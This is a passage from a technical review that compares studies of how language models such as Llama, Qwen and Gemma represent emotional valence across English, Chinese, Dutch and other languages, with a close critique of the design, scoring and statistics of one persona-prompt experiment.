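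The cross-language experiment is better evidence for a shared scale. Wu and colleagues fitted the program on one language and tested it on the other, using only words that appear in both sets of norms and rescaling all ratings from 0 to 1. The predictions were significantly better than chance in both directions, but less accurate than predictions within one language. So at least some features relate to valence similarly in English and Chinese.

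The degree of similarity is hard to judge because Wu and colleagues show the correlations only in a bar chart, without giving the numbers. The study used so many words that even a correlation of 0.01 was statistically significant, so significance alone doesn't show that the predictions were good. Wu and colleagues also don't say whether ratings were easier to predict for English words than for Chinese ones. A simple comparison would slightly favour Chinese because the Chinese norms are more reliable. Even a perfect predictor's correlation with noisy ratings is limited to the square root of their reliability, which is about √0.91 = 0.95 for the English valence norms and √0.97 = 0.98 for the Chinese ones.

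One set of figures in the study allows a comparison between the languages. To check the emotion spaces, Wu and colleagues trained a classifier to assign each word to one of the 26 emotions, where guessing would be right about 4 per cent of the time. At layer 15 of Llama, the classifier was right for 66 per cent of the English words and 75 per cent of the Chinese ones. Chinese scored higher in all six versions of the test on Llama and in four of the six on Gemma. These results count against the idea that emotion is encoded much more weakly in Chinese. But the words differed between the languages, and Chinese words for related emotions often share a character, which may make them easier to group.

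Prediction may have been weaker across languages than within them because the scale is only partly shared or the translations are loose. Disagreements between English and Chinese speakers would also limit prediction, even if the scale were fully shared. Suppose the model places each Chinese word where English speakers would place its translation. A program fitted on English would then reproduce the English ratings, and its correlation with the Chinese ratings would be no higher than the correlation between the two groups' ratings. Wu and colleagues suggest that their results reflect a mixture of universal and language-specific emotion.

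Wu and colleagues also used the features to change what the models wrote. For each emotion, they selected the features that contributed most, such as 45 of the 986 for *fear*, and added them to the hidden state as the model wrote. As they increased the strength, a separate classifier found more of the intended emotion in the sentences. In one Chinese example, Gemma described a last-minute sporting victory with excitement and relief, but with emptiness and sorrow when steered towards sadness. According to the note on the Chinese examples, the steering used features from the English emotion space, but according to another note in the paper, each language had its own. If English features changed the emotion of Chinese text, that would be stronger evidence for a shared scale than the predictions, because it would show that the model uses the same features when writing in both languages.

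### Comparing emotional texts in six languages

Reichman and colleagues studied whole texts instead of single words, and emotion categories instead of valence ratings. They started from a set of neutral sentences rewritten to express anger, fear, happiness and other emotions. They averaged the hidden states of all the tokens in each rewritten sentence, then averaged the results across sentences with the same emotion. This gave one list of numbers per emotion, called a centroid. They computed centroids the same way for eight collections of human-written texts in English, Spanish, German, Italian, French and Hindi, and compared them with those from the rewritten sentences.

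Their measure of alignment is cosine similarity. For two lists of numbers *a* and *b*, it is

cos(*a*, *b*) = Σ*ab* / √(Σ*a*² · Σ*b*²)

The cosine is 1 if the lists point in the same direction, 0 if they are perpendicular, and −1 if they point in opposite directions. The table below gives the average cosine between matching emotions, such as anger in the rewritten sentences and anger in the human-written texts.

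| Model | English texts | Texts in other languages |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B Base | 0.84 | 0.84 |
| Llama 3.1 8B Instruct | 0.93 | 0.94 |
| OLMo 2 Base | 0.88 | 0.83 |
| OLMo 2 Instruct | 0.90 | 0.89 |
| Ministral | 0.94 | 0.93 |

Only the base version of OLMo 2 scores noticeably higher on English. The rewritten sentences appear to be in English, since Reichman and colleagues give them readability scores that they otherwise compute only for English texts. An English reference should favour English texts, which makes the equal scores across languages more impressive.

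However, centroids for different emotions can also have a high cosine, because hidden states from the same model often share a large component whatever the text is about. Suppose the centroid for anger in English is (10, 1) and the centroid for joy in German is (10, −1). Their cosine is (100 − 1) / 101 = 0.98, although their second coordinates are opposite. If the common part, (10, 0), is subtracted first, the cosine becomes −1. Interpreting an average of 0.94 for matching emotions therefore requires the average for mismatched ones, such as anger with joy. If that were 0.90, the measure would mostly reflect what all texts have in common.

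As a control, Reichman and colleagues used a collection of mathematical word problems, which should not fit an emotional pattern. They report how well it matched the rewritten sentences on other measures, but not its cosine. One measure is how much the distances between texts were stretched, where 1 is ideal. The mathematical problems scored 29, while most of the emotional collections with a reported average scored close to 1. On another measure, called stress, lower is better. The mathematical problems scored 0.28, and most of the emotional collections scored between 0.17 and 0.25 in the same model. However, English news headlines (0.36) and German plays (0.29) fitted no better than the mathematical problems on this measure.

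They also trained probes to name the emotion of a text. In Llama 3.1 8B Instruct, average accuracy was 40 per cent for English and 45 per cent for the other languages. These averages include a collection of tweets on which accuracy was 11 per cent in both English and Spanish, the rate expected from guessing among nine emotions. Probes in three other models also scored 11 per cent on these tweets. But in the base version of Llama, the probes reached 55 per cent on the English tweets and 50 per cent on the Spanish ones. The emotion in the tweets is therefore detectable, and an error in the labels or the processing is a likely cause of the low figures. Without the tweets, the Instruct model's averages rise to 50 per cent for English and 54 per cent for the other languages.

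The collections also differ in genre and period. The English texts are Reddit comments, tweets and headlines, while the German ones are plays from the eighteenth and nineteenth centuries, the Hindi ones are short stories and the French ones are articles for children. A children's article may express emotion more plainly than a headline, which could hide an advantage for English. Only the two tweet collections share both a genre and a source. Where the probes worked on them, English was five points ahead, which is small compared with the variation between layers.

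Reichman and colleagues looked for the directions along which emotions differ most. The main one runs from happiness and excitement at one end to anger and fear at the other, and this order changes little from layer to layer. Valence, or pleasantness, therefore seems to be the most important distinction these models make between emotions. The researchers could also shift a text's apparent emotion by changing the hidden states. In Llama 3.1 8B, this raised the share of texts that the model labelled with the target emotion from 9 to 83 per cent in English and from 8 to 84 per cent in the other languages. Despite these similar averages, the method worked less well in Hindi, the language with the least training text, where the share reached 67 per cent in Llama and 46 per cent in Ministral.

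### Emotion-detection vectors that work in other languages

A more direct test is to extract a representation from a model in one language and use it in another. Xue, Nguyen and colleagues (2026) did this with function vectors, also called task vectors, in *Cross-lingual Functional Vectors for Emotion Detection in Large Language Models*. If a prompt contains several worked examples of a task, the model usually picks up the task from them. A function vector is a list of numbers meant to capture what the model picked up, so that it can do the task without the examples.

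To make one such vector, the researchers gave the model prompts with five sentences in one language, each followed by its emotion labels. A language model contains hundreds of attention heads, components that carry information from one part of the text to another. The researchers had already used an unrelated task to identify the heads that matter most for learning from examples. They averaged each of these heads' output over many prompts and summed the averages. They then added this vector to the hidden states while the model read a new sentence, with no examples in the prompt.

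They tested every combination of English, German, Chinese, Spanish and Russian. The table below shows some of the results for Qwen3-8B, a model from the Chinese company Alibaba. The figures are F1 scores averaged over the emotions, on a scale from 0 to 100. An F1 score combines the share of the model's detections that are correct with the share of actual cases it finds.

| Source of the vector | English text | German text | Chinese text | Spanish text | Russian text |
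|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No vector | 36.4 | 16.9 | 18.4 | 41.4 | 52.5 |
| English | 53.7 | 44.1 | 44.2 | 62.4 | 72.1 |
| Chinese | 51.5 | 41.3 | 43.5 | 60.5 | 71.2 |
| Same language as the text | 53.7 | 41.9 | 43.5 | 62.8 | 74.5 |

A vector from English improved the results for Chinese text as much as a vector from Chinese did, and the Chinese vector worked nearly as well on English as the English one. The vectors were also very similar, with cosines between 0.94 and 0.96. English had no special advantage as a source. In Llama 3.1 8B, when the prompt also contained misleading lists of colours and countries, the English vector gave the lowest average score of the five for every language, including English, and the Russian vector gave the highest. Scores varied considerably between runs, so this ranking may not be reliable. The result still contrasts with Schut and colleagues' experiments,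 in which steering directions from English sentences generally worked best.

The vectors could be similar because they all contain the instruction to answer with an English emotion word, rather than because they carry information about emotion. Xue and colleagues left the instructions and emotion labels in their prompts in English even when the sentences were in German, so every vector was computed from examples in which the right answer was an English word such as "fear". The scoring makes this explanation more likely, since when the prompt had no examples, only the first token of the answer counted, and a model got no credit unless it began with a label.

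The results with misleading prompts support the same interpretation. Without a vector, Qwen3-8B scored between 0 and 8, and it answered "yellow" when shown a frightening sentence. With the English vector, it scored between 38 and 59. A vector that only directed the model to the list of emotions could produce much of this gain, provided the model could already identify the right emotion from that list.

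The effect of examples in the prompt depended much more on language than the effect of the vectors did. The model scored 64.1 on German text with five German examples, but only 45.2 with five English ones. The examples may teach the model something about how German annotators use the labels that the vectors lose. Xue and colleagues have good evidence that a model represents the task of detecting emotion in much the same way in five languages, but it is less clear whether it also represents the emotions themselves in the same way. Repeating the experiment with labels in each text's own language would help to separate the representation of the task from that of the emotions.

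### Evidence of differences between languages

The clearest evidence against a fully shared scale comes from Radwan, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *A Shared Valence Axis Across Modern LLMs and Human EEG*. They mainly compared models with recordings of brain activity, but they also extracted valence directions in several languages. They wrote nine very short stories, each expressing one emotion or none, and had a model produce 50 paraphrases of each. For every story, they averaged the second-to-last layer's hidden states at the last token of each paraphrase. They then used principal component analysis to find the direction along which the nine averages differ most, and chose its sign so that joy was positive.

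This works surprisingly well in English. With Qwen3-4B, a randomly chosen positive film review lies further towards joy along the direction than a randomly chosen negative one 83% of the time, compared with 50% by chance. The positions of English words along the direction correlate at 0.70 with the valence norms of Warriner and colleagues.

When Radwan and colleagues repeated the procedure in Spanish and French, the directions agreed only in part. The cosine was 0.47 for English and Spanish, 0.46 for Spanish and French, and 0.16 for English and French. A cosine of 0.16 means an angle of 81 degrees, which is nearly perpendicular. It is still more than chance would produce, because two random directions in a space of 2,500 dimensions usually have a cosine within 0.04 of zero. Radwan and colleagues do not say which model they used for this comparison.

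The English direction could still work on French text even if its cosine with the French direction is low. Suppose that the first number in a hidden state carries valence in both languages, the second only in English text, and the third only in French text. The English direction might then be (1, 2, 0) and the French one (1, 0, 2), with a cosine of only 0.2. The English direction would still rank French words correctly, because the first number carries valence in French too. Wu and colleagues found a similar mix in their features, many of which are shared and many of which are not. The best way to measure how much of the scale is shared is to apply the English direction to French words and compare the results with French speakers' ratings.

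Radwan and colleagues did test transfer, but from other languages to English. They translated the stories into Japanese, Arabic and Russian, extracted a direction from each, and used it to sort English film reviews. With Qwen3-4B, the directions did no better than guessing. With mT0-base, a smaller model designed for many languages, all three did better than the English baseline. They conclude that Qwen3-4B is "English-centric".

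The evidence for this label is weak. Alibaba says the Qwen3 models cover 119 languages and dialects, so they were not built for English alone, although this doesn't show how much of their training text is English. Xue and colleagues found that the larger Qwen3-8B scored higher on Spanish and Russian text than on English, but the texts may differ in difficulty. Radwan and colleagues tested the directions only on English reviews, so they can't tell whether the Japanese direction works on Japanese text. If it does, Qwen3-4B encodes valence in Japanese well, but along a different direction than in English.

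The choice of layer could also explain the failure. Layer 35 of 36 comes just before the model produces its next word, and the logit-lens studies suggest that processing is most tied to the output language in the last few layers. The autoencoder study also found that languages shared a smaller proportion of emotion features at the later layers. A direction taken from the middle of Qwen3-4B might transfer much better. The success of mT0-base is equally consistent with this explanation and with an English bias, because mT0-base reads its input with a separate component that does not have to produce the next word.

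Arousal seems to be shared across languages even less than valence. Radwan and colleagues used the same method to extract a direction for arousal in different languages, and these directions were almost perpendicular. The English direction predicted people's arousal ratings of words poorly, so there may have been little representation of arousal for the languages to share.

There is also evidence of differences between languages in speech models. *Multilingual Emotion Neurons in Large Audio-Language Models* (Zhao, Koehn and colleagues, 2026) tested four models on emotional speech in 12 languages, looking for neurons that respond mainly to one emotion. Separate searches in eight of the languages found sets of neurons that hardly overlapped. The paper also estimates that, depending on the model, 30 to 59 per cent of the emotional response of the most selective neurons was the same in all languages.

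These figures probably understate what the languages have in common. Each language's recordings came from a different collection, so some of the apparent differences between languages may reflect recording or acting style, as Zhao and colleagues acknowledge. They also selected only the top 0.5 per cent of neurons in each language, and small changes in the ranking can replace much of that list. Neurons they identified by pooling evidence from several languages generally affected emotion recognition in new languages at least as much as those identified from a single language. Because speech conveys emotion through tone of voice as well as words, the results may not apply to written text.

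The most detailed study of emotion inside a commercial model, *Emotion Concepts and their Function in a Large Language Model* (Sofroniew, Kauvar and colleagues, 2026), did not compare languages, so it doesn't settle whether valence is represented in a form shared across them. Researchers at Anthropic identified vectors for 171 emotion words in Claude Sonnet 4.5 and validated them with English prompts. The vector for "surprised" did, however, favour a Chinese character meaning "shake" along with English words such as "shock".

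### Where a shared scale places each word

Even if a model represents valence on the same scale in every language, its associations could match those of English speakers or those of each language's own speakers. For example, Chinese speakers rate their word for *vacation* lower than English speakers rate theirs, and a model with a single valence direction could place the Chinese word at either level. A probe fitted on English would transfer well to Chinese in both cases, because the two groups of speakers agree about most other words.

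The view that valence is shared is therefore compatible with the view that English associations dominate, because the first concerns the scale and the second concerns where words fall on it. The English lead that Kwon and colleagues found in GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 could arise in a model that uses the same scale for English and Korean but learned the positions mostly from English text. A model with a shared scale could also give each language's word its own position, with *hug* higher in English than in Chinese. Researchers can distinguish these possibilities only by testing words on which speakers of different languages disagree.

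## The view that prompt language changes the judgement: the English, Dutch and Chinese experiment

Yuan and colleagues make the most direct case that prompt language changes a model's judgement. They asked Meta's Llama 3.3 70B and Alibaba's Qwen2.5 72B whether words were positive or negative, and both models agreed with English speakers much less often when asked in Dutch or Chinese than in English. However, the results are hard to interpret because the Dutch questions contained Chinese words and the Chinese questions contained Dutch ones, a design taken from an earlier experiment with people.

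### Nasal sounds and valence in Dutch and Chinese

Louwerse and Qu (2016), in *Estimating valence from the sound of a word*, tested whether a word's sound predicts its valence, although linguists have long treated the link between sound and meaning as arbitrary. They translated the large set of English norms into Dutch, German and Chinese, and gave each translation the English speakers' rating of the original word. They then described the words by up to 105 sound features and trained a program to separate the most pleasant fifth from the least pleasant fifth. In each language it classified 55 to 57 per cent of the words correctly, compared with about 50 per cent for guessing.

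The best predictor common to all four languages was whether a word starts with a nasal, a sound such as *m* or *n* that lets air out through the nose. Words starting with a nasal were slightly less pleasant than other words in Dutch, English and German, and slightly more pleasant in Chinese. The reported test statistics imply that an initial nasal accounts for only about 0.4 per cent of the variation in pleasantness in Dutch and less than 0.1 per cent in Chinese.

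Louwerse and Qu then ran three experiments to test whether people use this cue. They chose 100 Dutch and 100 Chinese words that English speakers had rated as neutral, half of which started with a nasal. Participants had about two seconds to press a key for "positive" or "negative". In the first experiment, they judged words in their own language. In the other two, Dutch speakers who knew no Chinese judged the Chinese words, and Chinese speakers who knew no Dutch judged the Dutch ones. The written Chinese words appeared in pinyin, the spelling of Mandarin in Latin letters, so that Dutch speakers could read them.

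Each time, Chinese speakers rated words starting with a nasal more positively than other words, and Dutch speakers rated them more negatively. The table gives the size of this opposite reaction as partial eta squared:

*η*ₚ² = *SS*_effect / (*SS*_effect + *SS*_error)

Here *SS*_effect is the variation the effect accounts for, and *SS*_error is the unexplained variation. A value of 0 means no effect, and 1 would mean no unexplained variation.

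| Experiment | Words | Participants | Partial eta squared |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Written, own language | 50 Chinese, 50 Dutch | 0.54 |
| 2 | Written, unknown language | 50 Chinese, 50 Dutch | 0.176 |
| 3 | Spoken, unknown language | 97 Chinese, 88 Dutch | 0.027 |

The 0.54 overstates how much a nasal affects any single judgement, because it is based on averages, which remove most of the random variation. A hundred people judging 100 words each give about 10,000 responses, but the degrees of freedom show that Louwerse and Qu analysed only about 200 averages. Meaning may also have affected the first experiment, because a word that is neutral to English speakers may not be to Chinese speakers. The experiments with unknown words avoid this problem, and their effects are much smaller. (For Experiment 2, the other statistics imply 0.24, so one of the published figures must be wrong.) The effect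 was weakest when people heard the words, although about 30 per cent of the responses in that experiment were missing. Louwerse and Qu call the effects small.

Later research supports the negative association of nasals in European languages better than the positive one in Chinese. De Zubicaray and Hinojosa (2024), in *Statistical Relationships Between Phonological Form, Emotional Valence and Arousal of Spanish Words*, also found that nasals are over-represented at the start of negative words, though all features of word form together predicted only about 3 per cent of the variation in valence. For Chinese, Körner, Röth and Rummer (2025), in *Names with /i/ Suit Positive Faces*, cite only Louwerse and Qu. *Extracting salient sublexical units from written texts* (Aryani, Conrad and Jacobs, 2013) describes a conflicting result from a study of poems with speakers of German, Chinese, Russian and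 Ukrainian. In all four groups, a high share of nasals went with a sad tone.

Zheng, Levelt and Chen (2026), in *The affective iconicity of segment and tone in Standard Chinese*, tested the question more directly. They played invented syllables such as *nil* and *til*, in each of the four Mandarin tones, to native speakers, who chose a positive or a negative face for each. Whether the syllable began with *n* or *t* made no significant difference to the valence judgements of the 135 people included in the analysis. Tone mattered much more, explaining about 8 per cent of the variation. With only two consonants, the study can't rule out an effect of nasals in general. But it suggests that pinyin without tone marks leaves out the most important part of a Chinese word's sound, at least for invented words. Zheng (2025), in *Versatility of phonemic pitch in affective iconicity and perceptual reorganisation*,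 analysed real words and found no significant effect of tone on valence.

### Five personas and two models

Yuan and colleagues labelled ANEW words as positive or negative according to English speakers' average ratings. They translated the words into Dutch and Chinese with Google Translate and checked the translations by hand. They assigned a persona in the system prompt, an opening instruction that tells a model how to behave. The user message then asked for a one-word answer on whether a word was positive or negative.

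For the monolingual personas, the system prompt and the question were in the same language. The Dutch system prompt, for example, told the model that it was a native Dutch speaker who spoke no other language. For the bilingual personas, the system prompt was in English and described a speaker of English and either Dutch or Chinese, while the question stayed in Dutch or Chinese. The table shows how often the answers matched the English labels.

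| Persona | Language of system prompt | Language of question | Llama 3.3 70B (%) | Qwen2.5 72B (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| English only | English | English | 99.17 | 96.33 |
| Dutch only | Dutch | Dutch | 56.17 | 21.00 |
| Chinese only | Chinese | Chinese | 86.67 | 35.50 |
| Dutch and English | English | Dutch | 49.67 | 67.50 |
| Chinese and English | English | Chinese | 82.83 | 25.83 |

The answer key comes from English speakers, so Yuan and colleagues warn against treating the Dutch and Chinese scores as ordinary accuracy. They use these scores to measure how far each persona moves a model away from English judgements. Making the persona bilingual lowered Llama's agreement with the key by 6.5 points for Dutch and 3.8 for Chinese. It raised Qwen's agreement by 46.5 points for Dutch and lowered it by 9.7 for Chinese. Yuan and colleagues conclude that both models adapt to the linguistic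 identity in the prompt, and that Qwen, which had more multilingual training, is more sensitive to it.

They explain part of the difference by sound. In their account, a Dutch or Chinese prompt activates that language's speakers' associations between sound and valence, including their opposite reactions to nasals. If this were right, it would be striking evidence that changing the language changes a model's emotional associations, not just its vocabulary.

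### Each question contained a word from another language

In the prompts printed in the paper's appendix, the English question contains an English word, the Dutch question contains a Chinese word in pinyin without tone marks, and the Chinese question contains a Dutch word. An illustration in the paper has the same swap. The Dutch question asks about *niao* and receives the answer "negative", while the Chinese question asks about *vogel* and receives the answer "positive". The English translations underneath both read "The word is bird", which hides the swap. Without its tone mark, *niao* can also mean "urine", so the negative answer may not be about birds.

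Yuan and colleagues made the exchange deliberately, to simulate a person judging a word from an unfamiliar language, as in the second experiment of Louwerse and Qu. This method makes sense with people, because Dutch speakers who know no Chinese can judge a Chinese word only by its sound or spelling. But a language model may have learned what the word means, even if its persona is not supposed to know.

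The scoring also differs from that of the human study. Louwerse and Qu used neutral words and told participants that there were no correct answers. Yuan and colleagues used words labelled positive or negative and counted an answer as correct if it matched the label. On a balanced list, Dutch speakers who knew no Chinese would get about half of the Chinese words right, and so would a model that imitated them perfectly. Llama's 56 per cent could therefore mean that it imitated a Dutch speaker well, or that it couldn't interpret the pinyin.

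This table arranges the monolingual personas' scores by the language of the question and the language of the word, which shows the gap in the design. Each filled cell gives Llama's score, then Qwen's.

| Question | English word | Dutch word | Chinese word in pinyin |
|---|---|---|---|
| English | 99.17 / 96.33 | not tested | not tested |
| Dutch | not tested | not tested | 56.17 / 21.00 |
| Chinese | not tested | 86.67 / 35.50 | not tested |

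The experiment used three combinations: English questions with English words, Dutch questions with pinyin words, and Chinese questions with Dutch words. Because the language of the question and the language of the word always changed together, their effects can't be separated. Compared with its English score, Llama scored 43 points lower with Dutch questions and pinyin words, and 12.5 points lower with Chinese questions and Dutch words. The language of the question could explain both drops, as could the language of the word or any mixture of the two.

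The two explanations rank Dutch and Chinese in opposite orders. If the language of the question explains the results, Llama agrees with English speakers more in Chinese than in Dutch. If the language of the word explains them, Llama agrees with English speakers more on Dutch words than on Chinese words in pinyin. The second ranking is easier to believe for Llama, because many Dutch words resemble English ones, while a pinyin spelling without tone marks often fits several Chinese words. Yuan and colleagues adopt the first ranking when they say Chinese prompts consistently improve Llama's performance on valence.

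The bilingual personas have the same problem. Under the Dutch–English persona, the model still judged Chinese words, which are in neither of the persona's languages. Yuan and colleagues used these prompts when they trained probes on the models' hidden states, so the exchange affects those results as well.

### *Restaurant*, *problem* and the explanation by sound

Yuan and colleagues illustrate their explanation with ten of Qwen's judgements. Their table lists the English, Dutch and Chinese forms of each word next to the answers, so readers could easily assume that the Dutch persona judged the Dutch form. The table below pairs each answer with the word that, according to the appendix, the prompt contained.

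| English word and label | Word in the Dutch question | Answer | Word in the Chinese question | Answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| death (negative) | *si wang* | negative | *dood* | positive |
| fear (negative) | *hai pa* | negative | *angst* | negative |
| worm (negative) | *qu* | negative | *made* | positive |
| problem (negative) | *ma fan* | positive | *probleem* | negative |
| robber (negative) | *qiang dao* | negative | *rover* | positive |
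| youth (positive) | *qing nian* | negative | *jeugd* | negative |
| restaurant (positive) | *can ting* | negative | *restaurant* | positive |
| health (positive) | *jian kang* | negative | *gezondheid* | positive |
| intellect (positive) | *zhi li* | negative | *intellect* | positive |
| relaxed (positive) | *you xian* | negative | *ontspannen* | positive |

The exchange matters a lot for *restaurant*, which Dutch and English spell the same way. The Dutch question asked about *can ting* instead, and Qwen called it unpleasant. The Chinese question asked about *restaurant*, which Qwen called positive, as an English speaker would. Because the two answers concern different strings of letters, the difference between them is not evidence that Dutch and Chinese speakers, or Qwen's imitations of them, feel differently about restaurants.

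Yuan and colleagues introduce the effect of nasals with the example *problem*. Qwen answered "positive" under the Dutch persona and "negative" under the Chinese one, which they say matches native speakers' intuitions. The Dutch question contained *ma fan*, which starts with a nasal. Dutch speakers in the human study reacted negatively to such words, so by this explanation Qwen should have answered "negative", but it answered "positive". The Chinese question contained *probleem*, which starts with *p*, so the nasal pattern doesn't apply, and Qwen's answer fits the word's meaning.

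The explanation by sound also fails for *problem* if each persona judged a word in its own language. The Chinese persona would then have judged *ma fan*. Chinese speakers reacted positively to nasals, so the predicted answer would be "positive", but Qwen answered "negative". The Dutch persona would have judged *probleem*, which has no initial nasal.

Of the words in the prompts, only *ma fan* and *made* start with a nasal. *Made* (Dutch for "maggot") fits the pattern, because Qwen called it positive when asked in Chinese. But Qwen did the same for *dood* ("death") and *rover* ("robber"), which don't start with a nasal. *Made* and *rover* are also English words with different meanings, which may have influenced the answers.

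Models can pick up some links between sound and meaning. *Do Language Models Associate Sound with Meaning?* (2025) tested models that process both text and speech on words whose sound suggests their meaning. Averaged over models and forms of input, scores beat the baseline on 84 per cent of the dimensions of meaning for natural words and 68 per cent for invented ones. Qwen could therefore be somewhat sensitive to sound, but sound contains too little information about valence to explain the scores Yuan and colleagues reported. Even with every feature, Louwerse and Qu's program got at most 57 per cent of words right. A model that used the same cues the wrong way round would get about 43 per cent right, still far above Qwen's 21 per cent.

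A proper test would compare the share of "positive" answers for words that start with a nasal with the share for other words, for each persona. If the explanation is right, the share should be higher for nasal words than for other words under the Chinese persona, and lower under the Dutch one. Yuan and colleagues could run this test on the answers they already have, but they report only selected examples.

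### Why a score of 21 per cent needs another explanation

The published percentages appear to come from 600 words, so guessing would give about 300 correct answers on a balanced list, with a standard deviation of √(600 × 0.5 × 0.5) ≈ 12. Qwen got 126 right under the Dutch persona, which is 14 standard deviations lower. Chance can't explain a score that low, and always answering "negative" could explain it only if about four fifths of the words were positive.

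Many of the answers may have been reversed. A model that is wrong 79 per cent of the time on a two-way question must have information about the right answer, because swapping its answers would make it right 79 per cent of the time. The reversal could happen in the model or in the scoring program, for example if the program paired a Chinese label with the wrong English one.

In the study's other task, Yuan and colleagues asked the models whether 648 invented words, such as *bowa* and *giki*, suggested a round or a spiky shape. Under the Chinese–English persona, Qwen reversed the expected answer for all ten example words in the paper and scored 19.29 per cent on the full list. Yuan and colleagues suggest that Chinese sound patterns interfered with the English labels. A swapped label is a simpler explanation, and checking the scoring program would show whether that happened.

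All ten example answers for the Chinese-only persona are correct, yet Qwen scored only 13.43 per cent with that persona on the full list. Either the ten words are very unrepresentative, or the examples or the score contain an error.

Another possibility is that many replies matched neither permitted answer. Yuan and colleagues acknowledge that their exact-match scoring partly explains Qwen's low valence score under the Chinese–English persona. If *u* is the share of replies that the scorer couldn't match, and *a* is the accuracy of the rest, then

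score = (1 − *u*) × *a*

If Qwen was only guessing when it gave a permitted answer to the Dutch questions (*a* = 0.50), a score of 0.21 would require 58 per cent of its replies to be unmatched (*u* = 0.58). If its permitted answers were as accurate as in English (*a* = 0.96), the unmatched share would have to be 78 per cent. Qwen could therefore have scored 0.21 whether it knew nothing about the words' valence or knew it almost perfectly.

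Replies could have gone unmatched for several reasons. Qwen might have replied "neutral" or "unknown" when asked about *can ting* while posing as someone who speaks only Dutch. A model might also answer in the wrong language. *Mechanistic Understanding and Mitigation of Language Confusion in English-Centric Large Language Models* (2025) reports that the smaller Llama 3 8B often switches to English when prompted in another language. A strict scorer would have rejected "positive" if the question required the Dutch *positief*. A small grammatical difference could also prevent a match. In the illustration with *vogel*, the Chinese answer has one more character than the form specified in the appendix.

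Studies of other tasks show that such problems can distort comparisons between languages. *Disentangling Question, Response, and Verifier Languages in Multilingual P(True) Self-Evaluation* (2026) scored ten models on exam questions in several languages. Pooled accuracy was 52.3 per cent by exact match and 65.8 per cent when another model judged the answers, and every model scored lower by exact match. *Mind the Gap... or Not?* (2025) describes a scoring program for mathematics problems that treated a point as the decimal separator, which could penalise correct answers in French and German, where a comma is used.

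The solution is to report unmatched replies separately. *Script Fragmentation and Format* (2025), which compares English with Bengali, does this with a "response error rate", the share of replies that don't begin with any valid answer. Yuan and colleagues don't report such a rate, and it can't be calculated from their ten valence examples, which contain only the permitted answers.

The number of words is also uncertain. Yuan and colleagues list 1,034 words for the valence task, but nine of the ten percentages can't result from any whole number of correct answers out of 1,034. For instance, Qwen scored 21.00 per cent under the Dutch persona, but 217 correct answers would give 20.99 per cent and 218 would give 21.08. All ten percentages fit 600 words exactly, with 126 correct answers for Qwen under the Dutch persona and 595 for Llama in English. The scores for the shape task do fit the 648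 invented words listed.

Yuan and colleagues may have dropped the words that English speakers rated near the middle of the scale, which would be reasonable and would help explain scores as high as 99 per cent. But they don't say how they chose the 600 words or how many were positive.

### What survives

Llama and Qwen matched English speakers' labels for nearly all the words when the question, the word and the persona were in English. This doesn't show that English has an advantage, because the study has no comparable result for Dutch words with Dutch questions or Chinese words with Chinese questions.

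When Llama was asked in Chinese and told to answer as someone who spoke only Mandarin, it still gave 87 per cent of the Dutch words the valence that English speakers give their translations. This fits a shared scale, or English associations applied everywhere, better than the view that the prompt language changes the judgement. It is weak evidence for either explanation, because Dutch and English speakers agree about most words.

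The comparison between monolingual and bilingual personas is the cleanest in the study, because the question and the word stay the same and only the system prompt's language and persona differ. The system prompt can change Qwen's output a great deal. Replacing the Dutch-only persona with the Dutch–English one raised Qwen's correct answers from 126 to 405 out of 600.

It is less clear that Qwen's judgements of the words changed. In the ten printed examples, Qwen got four right under each of these two personas, and its answers differed only for *fear* and *youth*. If those examples were typical, its score on the full list would hardly have changed, but it rose. A large fall in unmatched replies would explain this, because the printed examples contain only permitted answers. The examples may also be unusual. The full set of replies would show which explanation is right.

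Other studies give the general view better support. *BRIGHTER* (2025), a collection of texts in 28 languages labelled for emotion, includes a test that changes only the language of the instruction. The models tested, including Llama 3.3 70B and Qwen2.5 72B, tended to detect emotions more accurately with instructions in English than in the language of the text, although Qwen did better on Algerian Arabic with instructions in Modern Standard Arabic. Llama did particularly poorly with instructions in languages such as Hausa and Marathi.

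This is good evidence that prompt language affects performance, but a model could do worse because it understands the instruction less well, not because it judges the text differently. *Adding LLMs to the psycholinguistic norming toolbox* (2025), a guide to estimating word ratings with models, suggests a similar explanation. It reports that English prompts occasionally produced better estimates for words in other languages, perhaps because the models understood terms such as "concreteness" better in English.

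*Beyond Instrumental and Substitutive Paradigms* comes closer to showing a change in the judgement itself. Models rated energetic pleasant states as more ideal in English than in Chinese. They also chose a big smile as the ideal expression 73 per cent of the time with English prompts and 65 per cent with Chinese ones, a statistically significant but small difference. English prompts also often produced higher values for calm states and more emotional words. The paper calls this an "intensity bias", and part of it could be a tendency to give higher numbers and wordier answers in English, whatever the model is judging.

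Yuan and colleagues' experiment would be easy to fix. Presenting the same 600 words in English, Dutch and Chinese, and asking about each version in all three languages, would cover all nine combinations of word language and prompt language with 5,400 short replies per model. The Chinese words should appear in characters, with pinyin as a separate condition, and the persona should stay the same. If prompt language changes the judgement, a model should answer differently about *restaurant* when the question is in Chinese rather than Dutch, even though the word is unchanged.

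## What probes of the models' internal activity show

When Qwen's answers stop matching English speakers' labels, the language of the prompt may have changed how the model represents the words, or only how it replies. A probe helps distinguish these possibilities because it predicts valence from the model's hidden states without using its replies. Yuan and colleagues trained probes on both models, and when Qwen was prompted in Chinese, the probes did far better than its answers.

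### Results for Llama and Qwen

Yuan and colleagues used the same five personas and recorded hidden states at every tenth layer. For each recorded layer, they trained a small neural network to predict whether English speakers rate a word as positive or negative. Each network has 512 inputs, 256 intermediate units and an output score for each label. They trained it on 80 per cent of the words and tested it on the rest.

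The table compares the probes' accuracy (1 means no mistakes) with the share of answers that matched the same labels. It also gives the language of the words, since the Dutch questions contained Chinese words and vice versa.

| Persona | Word | Llama probe | Llama answers (%) | Qwen probe | Qwen answers (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| English only | English | above 0.99 from layer 30 | 99.17 | near 1 from layer 10 | 96.33 |
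| Dutch only | Chinese, in pinyin | peak 0.74, final layer 0.59 | 56.17 | below 0.75 | 21.00 |
| Chinese only | Dutch | about 0.90 in deeper layers | 86.67 | above 0.85 in middle and deeper layers | 35.50 |
| Dutch and English | Chinese, in pinyin | peak 0.78 | 49.67 | about 0.54 at the deepest layer | 67.50 |
| Chinese and English | Dutch | peak 0.92, at layer 60 | 82.83 | similar to Chinese only | 25.83 |

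Yuan and colleagues conclude that a model encodes valence more robustly when given a Chinese identity than a Dutch one. But the 0.90 figure is for Dutch words and the 0.74 figure is for pinyin, so the language of the words may explain the gap, as it may for the models' answers.

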